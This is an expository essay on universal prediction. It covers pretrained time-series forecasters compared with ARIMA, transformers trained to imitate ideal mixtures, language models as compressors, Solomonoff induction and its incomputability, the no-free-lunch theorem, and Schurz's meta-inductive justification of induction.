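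### Forecasting from 24 observations

To rule out leakage, Ebrahim and El-Kotory also generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. Each series had between 24 and 200 observations, and the task was to forecast the next 12.

With two years of monthly data from one seasonal process, the pretrained model TimesFM-3 had an error 42% lower than automatic ARIMA's, because the ARIMA procedure never chose a seasonal model for such short series. With four or more years of data, the procedure chose a seasonal model, and its error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. Repeating the value from a year earlier beat TimesFM-3 at every length. However, ARIMA and the repeated-value method had an advantage, because the experimenters supplied the period of 12.

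Pretraining also reduces the error that comes from having to choose a model. On three simple processes with 24 observations, automatic ARIMA's error was 10% to 14% higher than that of an ARIMA model given the correct orders. TimesFM-3 was at least as accurate as automatic ARIMA on two of these processes at nearly every series length. But an ARIMA model with the correct orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 comparisons, so background knowledge about the process still helped more than training on other series.

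Across all processes and lengths, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, compared with 2.22 times for automatic ARIMA. Four other pretrained models had worst-case ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so pretraining does not generally produce this reliability. TimesFM-3's reliability also did not extend to long horizons. On forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead, all three pretrained models in the test predicted a decline in series that had leveled off.

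Pretrained models also forecast better with a longer record of the new series, so pretraining shortens the wait for a usable forecast much more than the wait for the best one. When Sikder and Pillutla cut the history to the last 512 observations, the error rose by 15% for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6% for Moirai-2.0. On a smaller set of 12 tasks, it rose by 32% for TimesFM-3 and 29% for Timestral-209M. One likely reason is that 512 observations at 15-minute intervals cover less than a week and so can't show a weekly cycle.

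### Networks that imitate universal mixtures

Researchers cannot compare a network with the ideal mixture on real series, because nobody can calculate that mixture. They have instead trained networks on artificial data whose ideal predictor is known, at least in theory.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the broadest possible source of data, the output of random programs run on universal Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer that can run any program. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff's mixture over all computable processes, which no program can compute exactly, though the programs used in training had limited lengths and running times. Feder and Urbanke also report that the networks Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on random context trees matched the log loss of context tree weighting.

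In 2024, Ezra Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains whose probabilities changed from one series to the next. The ideal predictor for their data applies Laplace's rule to each context separately. A transformer can imitate it by finding earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counting what followed them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends this work to longer contexts. It also covers chains in which the probabilities after a long context tend to resemble those after a shorter one, so it helps to combine counts from several context lengths.

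Feder and Urbanke used series with a hidden structure. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other, and the code linking symbols to pairs differed in every series. After 1,024 symbols, the ideal mixture lost 0.038 bits per symbol more than a forecaster who knew the source, and a mixture that ignored the pairs lost 0.124 more than that forecaster. Transformers with two layers lost 0.134 and 0.143 more in two training runs, so they had gained nothing from the hidden structure. Transformers with eight layers and more training lost only 0.040 more in both runs.

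### When the new series is different

The same transformers fail as the theory predicts when the source is outside the training family. In another experiment, Feder and Urbanke trained a network on 64 symbols that stood for pairs under one fixed code, then scrambled the symbols. The network's excess log loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. A longer history would hardly help, because the ideal mixture's excess approaches a limit of 2.24 bits. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule can treat each of the 64 possible preceding symbols as a separate context, without assuming anything about pairs. Its regret bound implies that its average excess falls below 2.24 bits after about 6,000 symbols and below 0.03 bits after a million.

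A process can also be in the training family but too rare for the network to learn properly. The ideal mixture loses at most 20 bits even on a process with a weight of one in a million. But Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that this guarantee can disappear if training is even slightly imperfect.

Suppose a certain opening string occurs in one training series in a million, and one perfectly predictable series begins with it. A network could give both outcomes a probability of 1/2 for the next 10,000 steps after that string. This would add at most 0.01 bits to its expected total training loss, because the string is rare. But on the predictable series, the network would lose 10,000 bits. Li and Teng prove that the possible extra loss on a process is proportional to the network's excess training loss divided by the weight of that process.

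If the new series come from the same mix of processes as the training series, the average error increases by only about the excess training loss. If some processes are up to C times as common among the new series as in training, the bound on the average error grows like log C plus C times the excess training loss. This helps explain how a network can do well on a broad benchmark and very badly on an unusual series.

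### Language models as compressors

Large language models are the best-known pretrained predictors, and they also work on data very different from text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used the probabilities from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. Chinchilla reduced patches of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

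These percentages leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla is 140 gigabytes, so it would beat FLAC only on speech collections larger than about a terabyte. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that the model's size becomes negligible when one model compresses enough data.

The advantage is also large on text. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that transformer-based methods compress Wikipedia to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip, a descendant of the Lempel–Ziv algorithms.

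### The cost of training

Pretrained forecasters likewise do most of their learning in advance. According to Ebrahim and El-Kotory, the training data for TimesFM-3 contains more than a trillion observations. A single daily series would take 2.7 billion years to supply that many. Lucas Meyer and colleagues trained a smaller model, t0-alpha, on 540 billion observations in 28 hours on four graphics processors. Developers train a model once and can share it with any number of users, which makes pretraining a good option for people whose own series are short.

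But no amount of training provides a worst-case guarantee, because a frozen network is a fixed forecasting rule and every such rule fails on some series. A frozen network can also use only a limited amount of history. Timestral's training used at most 32,768 past observations, so a pattern that takes longer to repeat may never help its forecasts. A universal scheme can keep learning for as long as the series continues.

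### Restoring a guarantee for a few bits

Forecasters can mix a pretrained network with a universal scheme as a safeguard, just as they can with a standard model. With equal starting weights, the mixture's total log loss on the series is at most 1 bit more than that of the better of the two, regardless of the network's training.

After 100,000 symbols of the earlier series with scrambled symbols, the network's excess loss would be about 224,000 bits on its own and at most about 22,000 bits when mixed with the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule. The mixture's guarantee is still only as good as the universal scheme's, so on an unfamiliar series the forecaster has to wait through the scheme's full learning period.

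A plain mixture also switches to the universal scheme later than it should, because the scheme must first make up for its poor early forecasts. The fixed-share method can switch sooner, and its regret bound for one switch in 100,000 outcomes is about 19 bits.

Combining the two takes more care with numerical series, because models such as Timestral and TimesFM-3 output quantiles rather than probabilities. The user could convert the quantiles into probabilities for intervals, leaving some probability for values beyond the outermost quantiles. Alternatively, the user could average the quantile forecasts with exponential weights, but the bound on the excess loss is then no longer a fixed number of bits. If the quantile loss is always between 0 and 1, the bound for two forecasters over 10,000 outcomes is about 59 in total, or 0.006 per outcome.

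## Do universal schemes really do without assumptions?

The theorems on universal prediction guarantee good forecasts without any knowledge of the series, but each depends on an assumption about the process or on choices that the designer makes before seeing any data. They therefore don't get around David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that experience can't justify expecting the future to resemble the past unless we already assume that it will.

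### What the guarantees take for granted

| Guarantee | Assumption about the series | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Small regret for a mixture | None | The rival forecasters and their starting weights |
| A learning period that follows from the number of parameters | The process belongs to a stated family | The family |
| The lowest possible error rate for guesses | Stationary and ergodic process | How to encode outcomes as symbols |
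| The lowest possible squared error for real numbers | Stationary and ergodic process with a finite fourth moment | The scale, window lengths and resolutions |
| Solomonoff's bound on total error | Computable process | A programming language |

No finite record can prove that a process is stationary, because any record could be the start of a series that later changes. A regret bound does not require stationarity, but it guarantees little if all the predictors used for comparison are bad.

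The choice of weights can matter even when it looks neutral. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses Laplace's sunrise example. After 5,000 years of daily sunrises, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow at about one in 1.8 million. But the same rule gives only a 50% chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years, and zero chance that it will always rise. This happens because evenly spread weights give no weight to a bias of exactly 1. If we put half the weight on that bias and spread the rest evenly, the probability that the sun will always rise is already 11/12 after ten sunrises.

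The prediction also depends on how we encode the observations. Suppose the first ten ravens we see are black. If we record each raven as black or not black, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 92% chance of being black. If we record each as black, white or colored, the corresponding rule for three outcomes gives 85%.

An encoding can even reverse a forecast, as in this version of a problem raised by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a series begins with a thousand 1s, and a forecaster records these as they are but swaps 0s and 1s from the next outcome on. The record so far contains only 1s, so Laplace's rule gives another recorded 1 a probability of 99.9%, and the forecaster therefore expects a real 0. The regret bound for Laplace's rule holds in both encodings, but with the swap the rivals' forecasts are reversed too. We reject that encoding because of knowledge about the world that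 the series does not contain.

### Solomonoff's mixture over all computable processes

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture that seems to leave almost nothing to choose. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and toss a fair coin to write its program one bit at a time. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

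The sum counts only the part of each program that the computer needs to print x. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. The forecast probability of a 1 after x is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

Hutter explains that, apart from a constant factor, M is a mixture over all computable processes, each with a starting weight of 2^(−K). K is the process's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. In 1978, Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error, and *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this bound as the key result justifying the method. For binary outcomes, the bound follows from two results that apply to any mixture.

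1. By the mixture bound, the total redundancy never exceeds K bits, however long the series is.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared error in the probability of a 1 is at most 0.35 times the expected excess log loss at that step.
3. Adding up the steps, the expected total squared error is at most 0.35 × K.

If K is 1,000, the total is at most 347 over an infinite series, so the expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most 34,700. The process does not have to be stationary. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the binary digits of π. The mixture then gets at most about 1,000 of them wrong, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its log loss, which can't exceed about 1,000 bits in total. Methods that count contexts would probably be wrong about half the time forever, since the frequencies of the digits look like those of coin tosses.

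The bound on total errors doesn't limit when they occur. In one of Hutter's examples, a series repeats a single image whose shortest description takes a million bits. The bound allows about a million errors, although anyone would expect another copy after seeing one or two. A sharper bound, which accounts for what the record already shows about the process, allows only a few errors after the first image.

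After a long run of sunrises, the mixture gives a higher probability to the sun not rising on day 1,048,576 than on most nearby days, because that number is 2²⁰ and has a short description.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No program can compute M exactly, because it would have to determine which programs eventually print x, and no general method can do this. Running more programs for longer gives better and better lower estimates of M(x), but we never know how far below M(x) they still are.

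Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 that no other construction could do better, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal learner to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no learner can meet both requirements. If a program computes the learner's forecasts, the reversal argument gives a computable series on which the learner loses at least one bit per outcome, so it never detects the pattern in that series.

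A mixture over all computable processes therefore cannot be computable. Leonid Levin widened the class to include processes whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. Some of these processes can stop producing outcomes, so their probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. The mixture over this wider class belongs to the class, so it seems to escape Putnam's argument.

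However, the forecasts are ratios, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that no program can approximate these from below. Sterkenburg proves this by assuming that one could. We could then write 1s until the estimates show that the forecast probability of another 1 has passed 1/2, insert a 0, and repeat forever. The resulting series would be computable, yet the forecast probability of a 1 would exceed 1/2 just before each of infinitely many 0s. This contradicts the fact that the mixture eventually learns every computable series.

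Anyone who uses approximations must also decide when to stop improving them. If a program makes that decision, the forecasts are computable and Putnam's argument applies again.

The argument does not affect the results for stationary processes. Boris Ryabko's mixture over all Markov orders is computable, and it learns every stationary ergodic process on average. In the series that defeats it, 0s and 1s follow every context equally often in the long run, so any method that counts contexts predicts that series as if it were fair coin tosses.

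### Powerful predictors are long programs

A less ambitious goal is to learn every series that a program of at most n bits can generate. Legg shows that a computable predictor can do this, meaning that it eventually stops making errors on each such series, but only if it is at least about n bits long. If the predictor were much shorter, a program of fewer than n bits could generate a series in which every term differs from what the predictor predicts.

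Legg's own predictor is only slightly longer than n bits. It stores the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. To make a forecast, it runs all these programs in parallel until that number of them have printed enough symbols, then picks one whose output matches the series so far and uses its next symbol. The predictor needs the stored number, which no general program can calculate from n. A more powerful predictor of this kind therefore needs more built-in information, which it cannot get from the series.

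The difficult series take an extremely long time to compute. A single short predictor can learn every series for which, for all large enough n, some program generates the first n outcomes in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This predictor is too slow to use, since after 100 outcomes it may have to run 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs for 2.5 × 10³⁰ steps each.

Legg also proves that, beyond some value of n, we cannot prove from a given system of axioms that any particular predictor learns all these series, even though such predictors exist. He estimates that this happens at around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer.

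### How much depends on the computer?

Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer, or equivalently the programming language. An interpreter lets one computer run another's programs, so the lengths differ by at most the length of the interpreter. This bound stays the same however long the series is. But if the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the weights that two versions of the mixture give to the same process can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and 100 outcomes are too few to correct that.

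Hutter accepts that forecasts for short series can be arbitrary. He suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the series, so that the mixture has a long record to learn from and its forecasts are similar whichever reasonable computer is used to define it. This may well work, but the forecasts then rely on background knowledge.

Even a long series does not always remove the disagreement. Sterkenburg reports that for any two of Levin's mixtures, there are series on which their forecasts never converge. The forecasts do converge with probability 1 if a computable process generates the data, but those of computable approximations to the mixtures need not. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) concludes that defenders who use approximations because the mixture is incomputable can no longer dismiss the choice of computer by saying that all versions eventually agree.

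Sterkenburg adds that any computable forecasting method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's mixture for some choice of universal computer. The advice to approximate the mixture therefore rules out no computable method unless it comes with a reason to prefer a particular computer.

### Does the mixture justify a preference for simplicity?

Since the mixture gives more weight to shorter programs, many of its defenders see it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Hutter argues that no other reasonable choice of weights can do much better. If a short program computes some other set of weights, their bound for a process can be lower than K by at most about the length of that program.

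Sterkenburg is not convinced that simplicity matters here. He proves that every computable choice of positive weights over Levin's class yields the same set of mixtures, so we can describe any of these mixtures without mentioning short programs. The proof that the mixture learns every computable process only requires each process to have positive weight.

An infinite list forces some preference among processes. The weights sum to at most 1, so no more than 1,000 processes can have a weight of 1/1,000 or higher. But this doesn't determine which processes those should be, and the proof works equally well if they are ones we would call complicated.

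Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, see a resemblance between Solomonoff's mixture and neural networks, which can favor functions with short descriptions. They measured this preference with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but regards it as evidence of one particular bias. We still need an explanation of which data suit that bias.

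Sterkenburg does defend simplicity on other grounds. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his argument from statistical learning theory, which does not assume that the true hypothesis is simple. The learning periods for Markov processes show how simplicity can help even when the truth is more complex, since a low-order model can forecast better for years than one with the true, higher order.

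### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 appears to rule out any general advantage for learning. Under the theorem, if all series of 0s and 1s of a given length are equally likely, every guesser makes the same number of mistakes on average, because every possible past is followed by a 0 in exactly as many series as by a 1. Over 1,000 outcomes, the average is 500 mistakes, whether the guesser picks the more common symbol so far, picks the rarer one or tosses a coin.

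Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the theorem a radicalized version of Hume's skepticism. If all series are equally likely, the chance of a sunrise tomorrow is 1/2 even after a million sunrises.

But treating all series as equally likely amounts to assuming that the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin. Almost all such series have no pattern to learn, which is why learning doesn't help on average. Fewer than one in 500,000 series of 1,000 outcomes has a description 20 or more bits shorter than the series itself.

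The theorem is also compatible with regret bounds, which hold on every series. Feder and colleagues' randomized guesser makes at most 32 more mistakes in 1,000 outcomes than the better constant guess. If 900 of the outcomes are 1s, it makes at most 132 mistakes on average, compared with 500 for coin tossing. Its average number of mistakes over all series is still 500, because it makes slightly more than 500 on many patternless ones.

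Under log loss, Laplace's rule loses an average of 102.3 bits over all series of 100 outcomes, while always answering 1/2 loses 100. On a series with 95 ones, Laplace's rule loses only 32.8 bits. Trying to learn therefore adds 2.3 bits of loss on average but saves 67 on a series like this one, which makes it worthwhile if we think that patterns are at all likely.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that rejecting the uniform distribution is not enough. Loosely speaking, he proves that for any two methods, the first beats the second under as many distributions as the second beats the first. We would still need a reason to think that the world resembles the distributions under which learning works.

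Hutter's answer is to choose programs at random instead of outcomes. A series of 1,000 0s has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if each outcome is a coin toss, but at least 2⁻⁵⁰ if each bit of the program is a coin toss and a 50-bit program prints 0s forever. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends this kind of assumption on the grounds that our world is clearly full of structure. That is a sensible reason for using such a scheme, but it does not answer Hume, because all our evidence of structure comes from the past.

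Appealing to neutrality doesn't help either, because more than one distribution looks neutral. A binary series of 100 ones has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if all series of that length are equally likely, and 1/101 if all possible numbers of ones are equally likely. We can learn nothing from the past under the first distribution, while the second gives Laplace's rule.

### Schurz's meta-induction

Regret bounds don't require a distribution over series, and Gerhard Schurz uses them to justify induction. He builds on the work of Hans Reichenbach, who accepted in the 1930s that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. For example, if the share of 1s in a series approaches a limit, a forecaster who tracks the observed share will find it. But other methods might succeed when there is no such limit. As Schurz notes in *In Search for Optimal Methods*,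 we can't rule out in advance that a clairvoyant would do better.

Schurz's solution is to apply induction to the methods themselves. This is called meta-induction, and the argument has two steps:

1. A forecaster who combines all accessible methods, with weights that depend on their past success, will do about as well in the long run as the best of them on any series. This is a mathematical result and assumes nothing about the future.
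2. So far, scientific methods have predicted better than rivals such as horoscopes. This is an observation about the past.

So the combined forecast should now give scientific methods the most weight. If a clairvoyant starts to do better, the weights will shift toward the clairvoyant. The argument isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on science continuing to succeed.

In Schurz's original version, a method's weight is the amount by which its total loss is lower than the combined forecaster's, and methods that have done worse get no weight. For losses between 0 and 1 that don't penalize averaging, Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* gives a bound of √(K/n) on the average excess loss with K methods and n forecasts. With ten methods and 1,000 forecasts, this is 0.1, compared with 0.034 for exponential weights. Copying the most successful method so far is not enough,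 because the lead can change after every forecast.

The guarantee is weak in the short run. With 100 methods, Schurz's original bound does not fall below the maximum loss until after the hundredth forecast. Yet the argument needs a short-run guarantee, as Sterkenburg points out. If only the long run mattered, any forecast today would be justified, because a forecaster could follow horoscopes for a century and then switch to exponential weights without changing the long-run result.

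### Objections to meta-induction

These bounds are informative only if the number of rival methods is finite, and Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that optimality is not generally possible with infinitely many. Schurz's restriction to accessible methods is a reasonable reply, because people only have a finite number of methods to compare. A mixture can also cover an infinite list by using unequal weights, but these favor some methods over others from the start.

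People also keep inventing new methods, so Sterkenburg (2019) argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that the guarantee must cover a growing set of rivals. Under log loss, the designer can partly solve this by reserving some weight for each new method and treating it as having copied the combined forecast until it arrived. The mixture bound then limits the regret relative to that method from its arrival onwards. This does not help much if the best method is always one that has only just arrived, because the forecaster incurs this regret again each time.

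Another objection is that a scheme can give science the most weight and still not follow it. If science has ten times the weight of each of 100 rivals, it has only about 9% of the total, and the combined prediction can go against it when the rivals agree. Sterkenburg concludes that the second step requires the claim that science has been far more successful than its rivals, not just somewhat more. *Identification and indetermination in the meta inductive approach to induction* (2025) raises further problems for this step, even if the mathematics of the first is accepted.

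Sterkenburg also argues that meta-induction can only justify following science for now. If another method starts to do better, the same argument will justify following that method instead. He still considers this an important result, and possibly the closest anyone can get to a justification of induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, responds with a meta-inductive method intended to justify general conclusions as well as the next few predictions.

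Wolpert does not dispute the regret bounds. His theorem compares methods in isolation, whereas meta-induction uses correlations between their errors, which Wolpert describes as one of many "free lunches" that his theorem allows. But he accuses Schurz of assuming that all frequencies of 1s are equally likely, which he says conflicts with thousands of experiments in statistical physics. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction doesn't depend on any particular prior distribution. He seems to be right about this, since the bounds hold for each series separately.

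The more serious limitation is that the bounds only compare methods. If every accessible method began to fail, the combined forecaster would fail too, and the bounds would still hold. Meta-induction gives us a reason to prefer science to horoscopes, but no reason to expect science's next forecast to be accurate.

### What can "without background knowledge" mean?

Prediction "without background knowledge" can mean that the designer specifies a class of processes or competing forecasters but doesn't need to know which member is best. It can't mean that a scheme will forecast well on every series. Under log loss, the mixture bound limits the extra loss from not knowing the best member in advance.

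The choice of programming language matters less as the series gets longer. If a poor choice adds 10,000 bits to the bound on total loss, that is only 0.01 bits per outcome over a million outcomes. Over 100 outcomes it is 100 bits per outcome, so the forecasts could depend entirely on the choice of language. The claim to need no background knowledge is therefore much more plausible for long series than for short ones.

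A longer series does not make up for a badly chosen class, or for a badly chosen encoding when the class is narrow. For example, the alternating series 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is never learned by a mixture of constant forecasts. In Solomonoff's mixture, however, a program can undo any computable change of encoding, which adds only a fixed number of bits to the program's length. That mixture is not computable, though, and anyone who uses a computable scheme has to choose which patterns it can learn.
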